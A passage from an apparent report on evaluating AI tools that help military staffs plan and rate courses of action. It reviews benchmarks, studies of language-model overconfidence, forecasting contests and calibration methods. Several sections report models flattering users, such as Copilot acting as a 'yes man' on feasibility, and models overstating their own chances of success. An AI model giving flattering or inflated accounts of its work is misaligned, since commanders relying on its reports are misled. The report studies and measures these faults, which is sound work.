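Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge project, employs three of the paper's four authors and has a commercial interest in the subject. It advertises AI agents for planning staffs in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the news site Defense One. Low scores for models working from a single prompt could help it sell more elaborate systems, which the paper did not test. However, the company has released the documents, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so a rival or a sceptical headquarters can repeat the grading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also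 graded every brief, and Claude Opus 5 graded a sample of briefs from ten of the models. Both ranked the models they graded in much the same order as GPT-5.6 did.

### Trials with staffs and smaller studies

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College let a small number of students use a language model in four planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the trial using surveys and records of use. Students used the model mostly during mission analysis, and more readily when working outside their own specialty. For example, an artillery officer playing a logistics planner was much keener to use it for logistics than for artillery questions. Fewer students used it in the later steps, where staffs develop and compare courses of action, but those who did reported better answers.

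The college did not score the plans, so the trial does not show whether the model improved them. The students relied on the model most in the part of planning where MA-Bench found many omissions, and on subjects where they were least able to notice what was missing. A headquarters could address this by having a logistics officer check the logistics part of an AI assessment, regardless of who requested it.

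In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted a commercial platform from the data company Palantir to write courses of action for battalions. They trained a model on military manuals and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it misinterpreted data, handled graphics poorly and gave inconsistent outputs. Inconsistency matters for feasibility ratings too. If a tool rates the same bridge attack at 85% in the morning and 60% in the afternoon on the same information, at least one figure is wrong. Staff can test for this in a few minutes by submitting the same plan several times.

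Language models may also fail to say when an idea is unworkable. For *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, about possible military uses of language models. They called it a "yes man" because it treated nearly every use as realistic. Copilot acknowledged that a language model was a poor choice for monitoring network traffic in real time only after several rounds of questions, and they wrote that getting realistic remarks about feasibility "seemed near impossible". Its answers also changed from one day to the next.

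This is weak evidence about current planning tools. The model is old, and the researchers talked with it without counting its answers and asked about uses of technology, not military plans. But the prompt in *COA-GPT* told a model from the same family to explain why its own plan was feasible, which invites the same behaviour. A reviewer can check a newer tool by giving it a few plans that cannot work, such as a march that needs twice the available fuel, and seeing whether it rejects them.

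### Good plans and accurate ratings

In all of these trials, people or software judged the quality of the tools' output. None of the published results compares a tool's stated confidence with what happened, or even with an expert's verdict. The results show how well some tools plan and analyse, but not whether a tool that reports 85% confidence is correct about 85% of the time.

A tool can be good at producing viable plans but bad at judging which of its plans are viable. Suppose two tools each produce 100 plans, and evaluators find 97 of each tool's plans viable. The first tool rated its viable plans 95% likely to be viable and its three bad ones 20%. The second rated every plan 99%. Both would score 97% in a trial like DASH-3, but the commander could have used only the first tool's estimates to identify the three bad plans.

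A tool that scores well at planning can also seem better at assessing plans than it is. In DASH-3, 97% of the best software's plans were viable, so a tool that labelled every plan "feasible" would have been right 97% of the time on those plans. On the human plans from the same exercise, it would have been right 48% of the time. Staffs will often want software to assess plans that their own officers wrote, and neither DASH-3 nor MA-Bench tested that.

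The 97% is the share of plans that experts called viable, not the chance that a plan will succeed. A viable plan can still fail because the enemy does something unexpected or a radio breaks. If plans that experts call viable succeed 70% of the time, and the rest always fail, a tool with a 97% viability rate would produce successful plans about 68% of the time. The 62% from MA-Bench is the share of checklist items that a brief got right, which is even further from a probability of success.

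The Air Force could collect some of the missing evidence in a future sprint with little extra work. Its evaluators already judge whether plans are viable, and the briefing in DASH-3 included the chances that particular missiles and jammers would defeat particular targets. The organisers would need each tool to give a probability that each plan was viable, including the plans written by humans, before the evaluators gave their verdicts. They could then calculate Brier scores and check whether plans rated 90% were judged viable more often than plans rated 60%. The verdicts would still be only a proxy for whether a plan would work, so a good score would show that a tool could predict what experts think of a plan.

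## How well language models and people estimate the chance of success

Researchers have compared language models' stated chances of success with actual outcomes for software repairs, mathematical problems and world events, but not for military plans. They have made similar comparisons for people, including national security officials and intelligence analysts. A headquarters deciding how far to trust an AI's estimate of an 85% chance of success has to rely on this indirect evidence.

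### Where a model's probability comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The model produces "85%" as it produces any other text, by choosing words that are likely to follow the words before them. It can do this without consulting a record of similar plans. A high number follows naturally after a page arguing that the bridge attack is sound.

Training can raise the chance of success that a model states. Developers reward models for answers that people prefer, and often use a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct. Models may also imitate the way people express certainty.

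A language model's stated confidence may contain almost no information about whether its answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a task about the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high number mostly indicated which model had answered. The task was narrow, and other studies have found stated confidence to be somewhat informative.

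A tool can instead run the same question many times and count the answers. If 17 of 20 runs conclude that the battalion will reach the town, the tool reports 85%. That figure measures the model's consistency. If every run overlooks the bridge's weight limit, all 20 will agree and the tool will report 100%.

Developers can also train a separate predictor on past attempts with known results. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested this with three small language models on coding tasks. A simple statistical model used the language model's internal state as it chose each action to estimate whether the task would succeed. If 70% of the training attempts succeeded, such a predictor's estimates may be far too high in a setting where only 30% do. It also needs access to the language model's internal state, which suppliers of commercial models may not give.

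*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence on how well language models are calibrated as mixed. It cites a finding that large models with suitable prompts were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Results are worse when models predict whether a long series of actions will work, a task closer to judging a plan.

### Before, during and after the work

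Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software repairs to make, typically changes of about 100 lines across four files. One copy of each model did the repair, and another estimated the chance that the repair would pass the project's tests. The estimating copy could read files but couldn't run the tests. Some estimates came before the work began, when the copy had only the task and the existing code. Others came a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, or after the repair was finished.

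| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate in the table is too high. Seeing the finished repair raised the average only for GPT, and only slightly, but it raised confidence a great deal on some tasks. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimate before the work was 45%, because the exact name of a setting in the underlying software was unknown. After seeing the repair, which failed, the estimating copy wrote that the logic "seems sound" and gave 82%.

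Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished solution makes reviewers focus on whether it looks right instead of how hard the task is. Standard reviewers listed the repair's good features and rarely tried to show that it was wrong. A written plan can have the same effect. A staff officer may worry that nobody knows how much weight a bridge can bear. Once a plan has the first company crossing at 14:00, it is harder to notice that the bridge's capacity is still unknown.

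The estimates made before the work were also slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures than those made after it. Kaddour and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The figure was 64% before the work and 55% after it for Claude, 62% and 58% for GPT, and 53% and 51% for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but all three are in the same direction.

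Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. It fell by an average of 46 points on repairs that succeeded and 38 points on repairs that failed, so a commander who watched the tool's confidence fall during an operation would have learned little about whether to stop.

### Telling the model to look for faults

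Kaddour and colleagues also told the estimating copy to look for problems before giving a probability. In one case, a repair meant to make a library website return an extra identifier failed. The standard reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer traced the data further, noticed that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

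With the instruction, the three models together gave 45% of failed repairs at least a 70% chance of success, down from 72% without it. They were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The improvement had different causes in different models. The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so it did not help GPT tell good repairs from bad. Statistical recalibration, which adjusts scores using past results, worked better. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Those two models may have found real faults, although the difference between successes and failures was not statistically significant for either.

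A staff can give a tool the same instruction to be critical of a plan, and any specific fault the tool finds is worth checking. The lower estimate is harder to interpret. If the tool takes 12 points off every plan when told to be critical, the drop from 85% to 73% is not evidence against the bridge attack.

Agreement among models from several companies is also weak support for a plan. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work about whether a repair would pass, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the fault-finding instruction, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. The staff should still investigate when models disagree.

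### Differences between models

Overconfidence varies between model families. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before they attempted it. Every model was overconfident. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they would solve, although most were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before giving its estimate.

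In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept about half the offers, and its profits rose. It became more cautious but no better at telling which jobs it could do. Even after repeated failures, none of the models lowered its average estimate of its chance of success to 50%.

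The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they lost money because those estimates were too high. A commander with a sensible rule, such as accepting only plans with at least an 80% chance of success, would likewise make bad decisions if plans the tool rated at 80% succeeded only half the time.

In a third experiment, on longer software repairs, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 in Kaddour and colleagues' study fell. The Sonnet models judged their own progress, while Opus 4.5 was judged by a separate copy whose prompt mentioned signs of confusion. The wording of the prompt and the choice of assessor may therefore affect the estimate as much as the state of the work does.

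### Whether overconfidence is shrinking

Three studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models. One of them, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), compared the large open model GLM-5.2 with two small ones on tasks such as configuring a server through typed commands. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, and the small models by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Small models are attractive for a field headquarters because they can run on a local computer when the connection is poor, but the headquarters can't assume that a large model's record applies to them.

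Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it had only the relevant documents, and slightly overconfident in its surest answers when irrelevant ones were mixed in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the real gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

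The largest gap between estimated and actual success came from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The average estimate was 61.7%, but the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since the model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

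| Study | Model | Task | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez | Fable 5 | Questions, relevant documents only | 92% | 89% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Computer tasks, easier set | 86% | 73% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions, relevant documents only | 98% | 83% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repairs, after the work | 73% | 35% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Unsolved mathematical problems | 62% | 10% |

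Some recent models appear less overconfident, but much of the difference comes from testing them on tasks they usually complete. A model that succeeds 89% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 11 percentage points. Large gaps between confidence and actual success remain when models attempt tasks near the limit of their ability. Nobody has published results from the same difficult test on successive generations of models up to the current ones, so it is unproven that overconfidence is going away.

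The way Khaitan and colleagues assembled their problems probably widened the gap, because a model that picks the problems it rates highest tends to pick ones it has overrated. Staffs do something similar when they choose the top-rated course of action. Suppose ten plans each have a 60% chance of success, and a tool's ratings are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will average about 75%. A tool that isn't overconfident overall can therefore still overrate the plan the commander sees by about 15 points.

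Training a model on its own results can reduce overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model do household tasks in a text-based game and, at every step, estimate its chance of finishing. Training rewarded estimates that matched the eventual result. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 points to less than 12.

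The model learned to recognise tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would work. A commander comparing three ways to reach the same town needs to make that second kind of judgement. The training also used 2,880 attempts with known results (120 rounds of 24), and no army has that many comparable attacks to learn from. A simulation could supply them, but the model would learn how often plans work against the simulation's enemy rather than a real one.

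### Forecasts of political and military events

Language models have become very good at forecasting world events. ForecastBench continually tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Some of the test's questions come from a database of armed conflicts and others from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

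Other contests had similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

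The claim of parity has critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench uses superforecasts from 2024, a weakness the institute also acknowledges. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the market questions, on which entrants receive the current market price. By August 2026, no entrant had beaten that price by a statistically convincing margin. A good score may therefore depend partly on information already in the market price, and no such price exists for a secret plan.

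These rankings use overall accuracy, which combines calibration and discrimination, so they don't show whether events rated 85% likely happened 85% of the time. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports what it calls calibration consistency for forecasts of an unfolding war. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, but this isn't evidence of good calibration. The measure is one minus the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, which can reward overconfidence. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% scores 0.58, while one who always says 100% scores 0.70.

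A model can fail on less familiar conflicts. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two models could predict escalating violence in 22 countries. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in every case from the countries with little English-language news coverage. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the most heavily covered countries, where five escalations occurred. A simple regression on eleven features, with no country names, outperformed both. Both models are well behind current ones, but a staff can test for the same fault by changing an important fact in a plan and checking whether the model's rating changes.

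Planning also requires conditional forecasts. The staff must compare what will happen if the battalion attacks over the bridge with what will happen if it waits for the ford. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts it quotes expected gradual improvement but still ranked the models below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

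Researchers can test forecasts of what would happen if one thing changed by copying a saved strategy game, making the change and playing out both versions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a game about building civilisations, and presents the results of these conditional forecasts as a demonstration. On ordinary yes-or-no questions about the game, the best of nine selected models, GPT-5.1, had a Brier score of 0.220, only a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

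*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that, in the same game, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities such as territory and treasury. When a quantity's growth was accelerating but could suddenly stop, the models extended the trend and set the top of their range far too high. Yes-or-no scoring hid this error. Steady growth did not cause it, so the finding is a warning more about accelerating trends, such as an enemy's apparent collapse, than about an ordinary march.

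### How people compare

Friedman's 2025 study collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from about 2,000 national security officials in NATO and partner countries. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time. They also leaned towards judging statements true. A staff can guard against that by asking some officers for the chance that a plan will succeed and others for the chance that it will fail, since the two averages should add up to 100%. Two minutes of training improved the officials' accuracy.

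Intelligence analysts have done much better. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Calibration and discrimination were both very good, and the main error was underconfidence, meaning the forecasts were less certain than the analysts' knowledge justified. The analysts were writing about regions they followed professionally, while Friedman's officials answered survey questions on a range of subjects. This probably explains part of the gap, and it suggests that the human standard for judging an AI tool depends heavily on which people a headquarters has.

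Neither group was judging its own plans. People are often too optimistic about their own projects, even when they know that similar ones ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, and predicted 49 days if everything went badly. They took 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had expected.

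People predicting when somebody else would finish did not show this optimism. Planners tend to imagine their own plan going as intended, while outsiders are more likely to consider how similar projects usually go. The standard remedy is to start from the base rate. If four of the last ten similar river crossings met their timetable, the staff should start near 40% and then look for reasons to raise or lower that estimate.

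Having an outsider estimate the chance of success seems to help language models less than it helps people. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the copy of the model that made the estimate had not done the repair, but it was still far too optimistic. Using a model from a different company did not reliably help either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, Gemini gave GPT's repairs higher estimates than its own. An AI tool may need the record of past operations to rate plans accurately, but nobody has published a test of whether that record corrects its ratings.

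### What carries over to military plans

A tool that asks a language model for a feasibility score gets it the same way as in the software studies. A finished, coherent solution is also tempting to trust. Evaluators should therefore expect ratings to be too high until results show otherwise. The rankings may be more useful than the percentages, as they were in mathematics, although in the software repairs even the rankings were often close to chance.

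The size of the error varies by task, so it can't be used to correct estimates for other tasks. GPT models were overconfident by about 16 percentage points on documents, 38 on software repairs and 51 on mathematics. If a plan is given an 85% chance of success, subtracting any of these figures would only produce another unsupported estimate.

Unlike a software fault, an enemy also reacts. If the bridge is the obvious route, the defenders may mine it, and a tool that is right about the bridge today can be wrong tomorrow because the enemy has responded to what the tool's own side did. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against their game's rule-based opponents may not transfer to adaptive, human-like ones. An enemy with similar software might be able to predict which route the tool will rate highest.

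A short track record is a poor test of estimates for rare disasters. Suppose a tool gives each operation a 1% chance of catastrophic loss when the true chance is 3%. Thirty independent operations would still pass without a catastrophe about 40% of the time.

Military planning also provides less feedback than software repair. Software tests show within minutes whether each repair works, but a headquarters learns the results only of the plans it carries out. If it rejects every plan given less than a 60% chance of success, it will never find out whether those estimates were too low.

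## Measuring calibration when outcomes are known

Training exercises can supply some of the missing feedback, because a unit can carry out plans there that a commander would reject in war. Suppose a staff has an AI tool score 200 exercise plans, and umpires then record whether each plan works. The tool gives only three different scores:

| Tool's score | Plans | Plans that worked | Success rate | Gap |
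|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 points |
| 40% | 40 | 14 | 35% | 5 points |
| All plans (average 74%) | 200 | 120 | 60% | 14 points |

The staff can get from raw scores to a judgment about the tool in six steps:

1. Fix each score before the exercise starts, and store it with the plan, the definition of success and the version of the tool.
2. Record what happened to every scored plan, including those that nobody carried out. The umpire should not know the score, because someone who has seen a 90% may be generous in a borderline case.
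3. Group plans with the same or similar scores.
4. Compare the average score in each group with the share of its plans that worked.
5. Calculate the measures described below.
6. Test the tool, and any correction to its scores, on new plans.

Outcomes can be hard to record. In their study of Canadian intelligence forecasts, Mandel and Barnes had subject experts track what happened after each one. About 20% of the forecasts with a numerical probability had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main results, then added them back with partial marks of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 to check whether leaving them out mattered. The average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still very good. A staff can run the same check with exercises whose results are disputed.

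### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram graphs the fourth step, with the tool's score on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated tool lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. All three points in the example are below the diagonal, and the one at 90% is furthest from it. If the points formed a flat line, plans with high scores would work no more often than plans with low ones. The diagram should also show how many plans each point represents.

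Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average absolute gap between score and success rate, with each group weighted by its share of the plans. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.14. The tool's average overconfidence is also 14 points, but only because every gap is in the same direction. A tool that rated half its plans 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low would have a calibration error of 0.20 but no average overconfidence.

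Most tools give many different scores, so evaluators have to decide which ones to group, and that choice can change the measured calibration error. Suppose a tool scores 50 plans at 80%, of which 60% work, and another 50 at 60%, of which 80% work. If evaluators put all 100 plans in one group, the average score and the success rate are both 70%, so the calibration error is zero. If they group the plans by score, the error is 0.20. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports this kind of underestimate in its experiments, even with 15 groups.

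Very small groups cause the opposite problem, because chance alone produces gaps. If the tool in the example had been perfectly calibrated, its expected calibration error on these 200 plans would still have averaged about 0.04. With 40 plans in the same proportions, it would have averaged about 0.09. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of groups grows with the number of cases. The diagrams are also sensitive to the number of groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal groups, and the three diagrams differed drastically. Evaluators should therefore choose the groups before they see the outcomes, or use an automatic method such as the isotonic regression described below.

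A low calibration error does not prove skill either, because a model that always stated the base rate would have an error of zero. Hathidara makes this point about the small model that learned to predict its own success in household tasks. Much of its improvement in calibration came from learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the training method, while about 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts.

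### The Brier score and the base rate

The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. A plan rated 90% likely to work adds 0.01 (0.1 squared) to the total if it works and 0.81 (0.9 squared) if it fails. The average over the 200 plans is 0.246.

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than their real opinion. In today's version of his score, a forecaster who believes a plan has a 70% chance of success can expect an average penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counted the errors for rain and for no rain separately, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's. He also gives an early example of overconfidence. In 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the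 forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

A Brier score means little until it is compared with the base rate. When 60% of plans work, forecasting 60% for every plan scores 0.240, so the tool's 0.246 is slightly worse than using the base rate alone. When 95% of plans work, forecasting 95% for every plan scores about 0.048, so even a tool that scored 0.06 would be worse than the base rate. The Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the tool's score to the base rate's score. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts only as good as the base rate, and −0.025 for the tool in the first example.

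In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that 96.6% of them were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes were rare. But the percentage correct also did not show how informative Finley's warnings were. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 tornado warnings and fewer than 1% of his other forecasts.

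In 1973 Murphy had worked out how to separate these effects by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

> Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

In the formulas below, N is the total number of plans and nₖ is the number in group k. Group k has score pₖ and success rate oₖ, and o is the success rate of all the plans. The symbol Σ means a sum over the groups.

| Part | What it measures | Formula | In the example |
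|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Squared gap between score and success rate (lower is better) | Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² | 0.0235 |
| Resolution | How far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate (higher is better) | Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² | 0.0175 |
| Uncertainty | How hard the plans are to predict from the base rate alone | o(1 − o) | 0.2400 |

The 90% group shows why the split works. The forecast was off by 0.1 for each of the 70 plans that succeeded and by 0.9 for each of the 30 that failed, so the average squared error was 0.25. Of that, 0.04 is the squared gap between 90% and 70%. The other 0.21 would remain even if the tool had given these plans 70%, because some succeeded and others failed. A tool with good resolution reduces this second kind of error by sorting plans into groups that mostly succeed and groups that mostly fail.

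*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution is greater than its reliability term. In the example, the tool's ability to sort plans (resolution) lowers its Brier score by 0.0175, but its overconfidence (reliability) raises the score by 0.0235, so the tool does worse than the base rate.

Forecasters can tell likely successes from likely failures and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that researchers gave their own trials a 60% chance on average of meeting the main goal, and 43% did. In 77% of comparisons between a success and a failure, the success had the higher forecast, which is moderately good discrimination. But the researchers' Brier score of 0.25 was no better than if they had forecast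 the base rate every time. On whether a trial would finish on time, they scored 0.52, much worse than the 0.14 they would have scored with the base rate. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar result for software repairs. The estimates GPT made after the work had a Brier score of 0.40, when answering 35% every time would have scored 0.23.

Mandel and Barnes's analysts forecast more accurately than the tool. The events they forecast had the same uncertainty as the invented exercise plans, 0.240, so the two sets are equally hard to predict from the base rate. The analysts' reliability term was 0.016 and their resolution 0.182, which gives their Brier score of 0.074. Most of their advantage came from better distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, rather than from better calibration.

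### Correcting the scores

Because the tool's scores contain information, the staff can improve them by recalibration, which replaces each score with a probability based on past results. If the staff reads 90% as 70%, 70% as 60%, and 40% as 35%, the reliability term falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.2225, about 7% better than always forecasting the base rate.

Subtracting the average overconfidence of 14 points from every score works less well, because it would turn 90% into 76%, which is still too high, and 40% into 26%, which is too low. Two standard methods vary the size of the correction.

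Platt scaling fits a smooth curve using two numbers. It converts each score into odds, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1, and takes the logarithm. It then multiplies the logarithm by one number, adds the other, and converts the result back to a probability. The multiplier makes scores more or less extreme, and the added number moves them all up or down. The best fit for the example multiplies by about 0.53 and subtracts about 0.24, which turns 90%, 70% and 40% into 71%, 55% and 39% and gives a Brier score of 0.224. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it can work with a fairly small record, but it will not correct errors that do not follow such a curve.

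Mandel and Barnes used a related method to correct the analysts' underconfidence. They multiplied the logarithm of each forecast's odds by 2.2, which turns a forecast of 60% into about 71%. The typical gap between forecast and frequency fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. Because the analysts worked with a fixed list of probabilities, Mandel and Barnes also tried moving each forecast to another value on that list, such as from 75% to 90%, which reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A staff could likewise put its correction on a card that lists the tool's scores beside the corrected figures.

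Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. It starts with the success rate at each score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the rates are in the wrong order. In the example the rates already rise with the scores, so the method returns 70%, 60% and 35%. If only 50 of the 100 plans scored 90% had worked, their success rate would have been below the next group's 60%, so the method would have merged the two groups and given both a rate of 54% (86 out of 160).

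Dimitriadis and colleagues also use isotonic regression to draw reliability diagrams, so that nobody has to choose how to group the forecasts. For one set of the Niamey forecasts, it gave every rain forecast between 40% and 81% the same corrected value of 48%, because the record contained no sign that rain was more likely at the top of that range than at the bottom. The method can fit any relationship in which the event becomes more frequent as the forecast rises, but with few cases it also fits random variation.

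Neither method improves discrimination, because Platt scaling keeps the plans in the same order as long as the multiplier is positive, and isotonic regression can only keep the order or create ties. If ties count as half, a randomly chosen successful plan in the example outranks a randomly chosen failed one 64% of the time, both before and after either correction. A commander who sees two courses of action at 90% will see both at 70% afterwards and still have no reason to prefer one. Only new information or a better tool can distinguish them. A negative multiplier would mean that plans with higher scores fail more often, and the staff should then stop using the scores until it finds out why.

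The figure of 0.2225 is somewhat too favorable, because the staff tested the correction on the same plans they used to derive it. A fairer check, correcting each plan's score using only the other plans in its group, gives a Brier score of 0.229. That is still better than the 0.242 from giving each plan the success rate of the other 199. The best test is a new set of exercises. Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling cut the calibration error of GPT's estimates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for telling the model to look for faults, but they don't describe testing it on repairs left out of the fit. GPT's estimates also barely separated good repairs from bad, so a correct adjustment would have put nearly all the estimates close to the base rate of 35%.

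### How many plans are enough

Of the 100 plans scored 90%, 70 succeeded. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the true success rate for such plans is plausibly anywhere from 61% to 79%. The margins are about 12 points for the 60 plans scored 70% and 15 points for the 40 plans scored 40%, so only the 90% score is clearly too high. If a score of 70% were exactly right, chance would still produce 36 or fewer successes out of 60 about 6% of the time.

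The comparison with the base rate is even less certain, because the tool's Brier score is worse by only 0.006, with a margin of about 0.03 either way. These 200 plans are enough to show that the tool's 90% scores are miscalibrated, but not enough to show whether its uncorrected scores are better or worse overall than giving every plan 60%.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The staff would need about 400 plans scored 90% to know their success rate to within 4.5 points instead of 9, and adding plans scored 40% would not narrow that margin.

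These margins assume that the plans succeed or fail independently, but plans from the same exercise often do not. If one storm ruins ten plans, the staff should not count them as ten independent failures. Hathidara similarly warns against treating every step of an attempt as a separate case, since all the steps share one outcome. A staff with 200 plans from 20 exercises can get more realistic margins by repeatedly drawing 20 whole exercises at random from the record, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the results vary.

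Rare failures take the most data to measure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for this: after n cases without a failure, where n is more than 30, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. Fifty operations without a disaster are therefore compatible with a 6% chance of disaster in each. Few headquarters will ever be able to test a claim of 99% safety this way, because showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, or almost six years at one a week. If one trial fails, it takes about 475 trials.

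### Records that mislead

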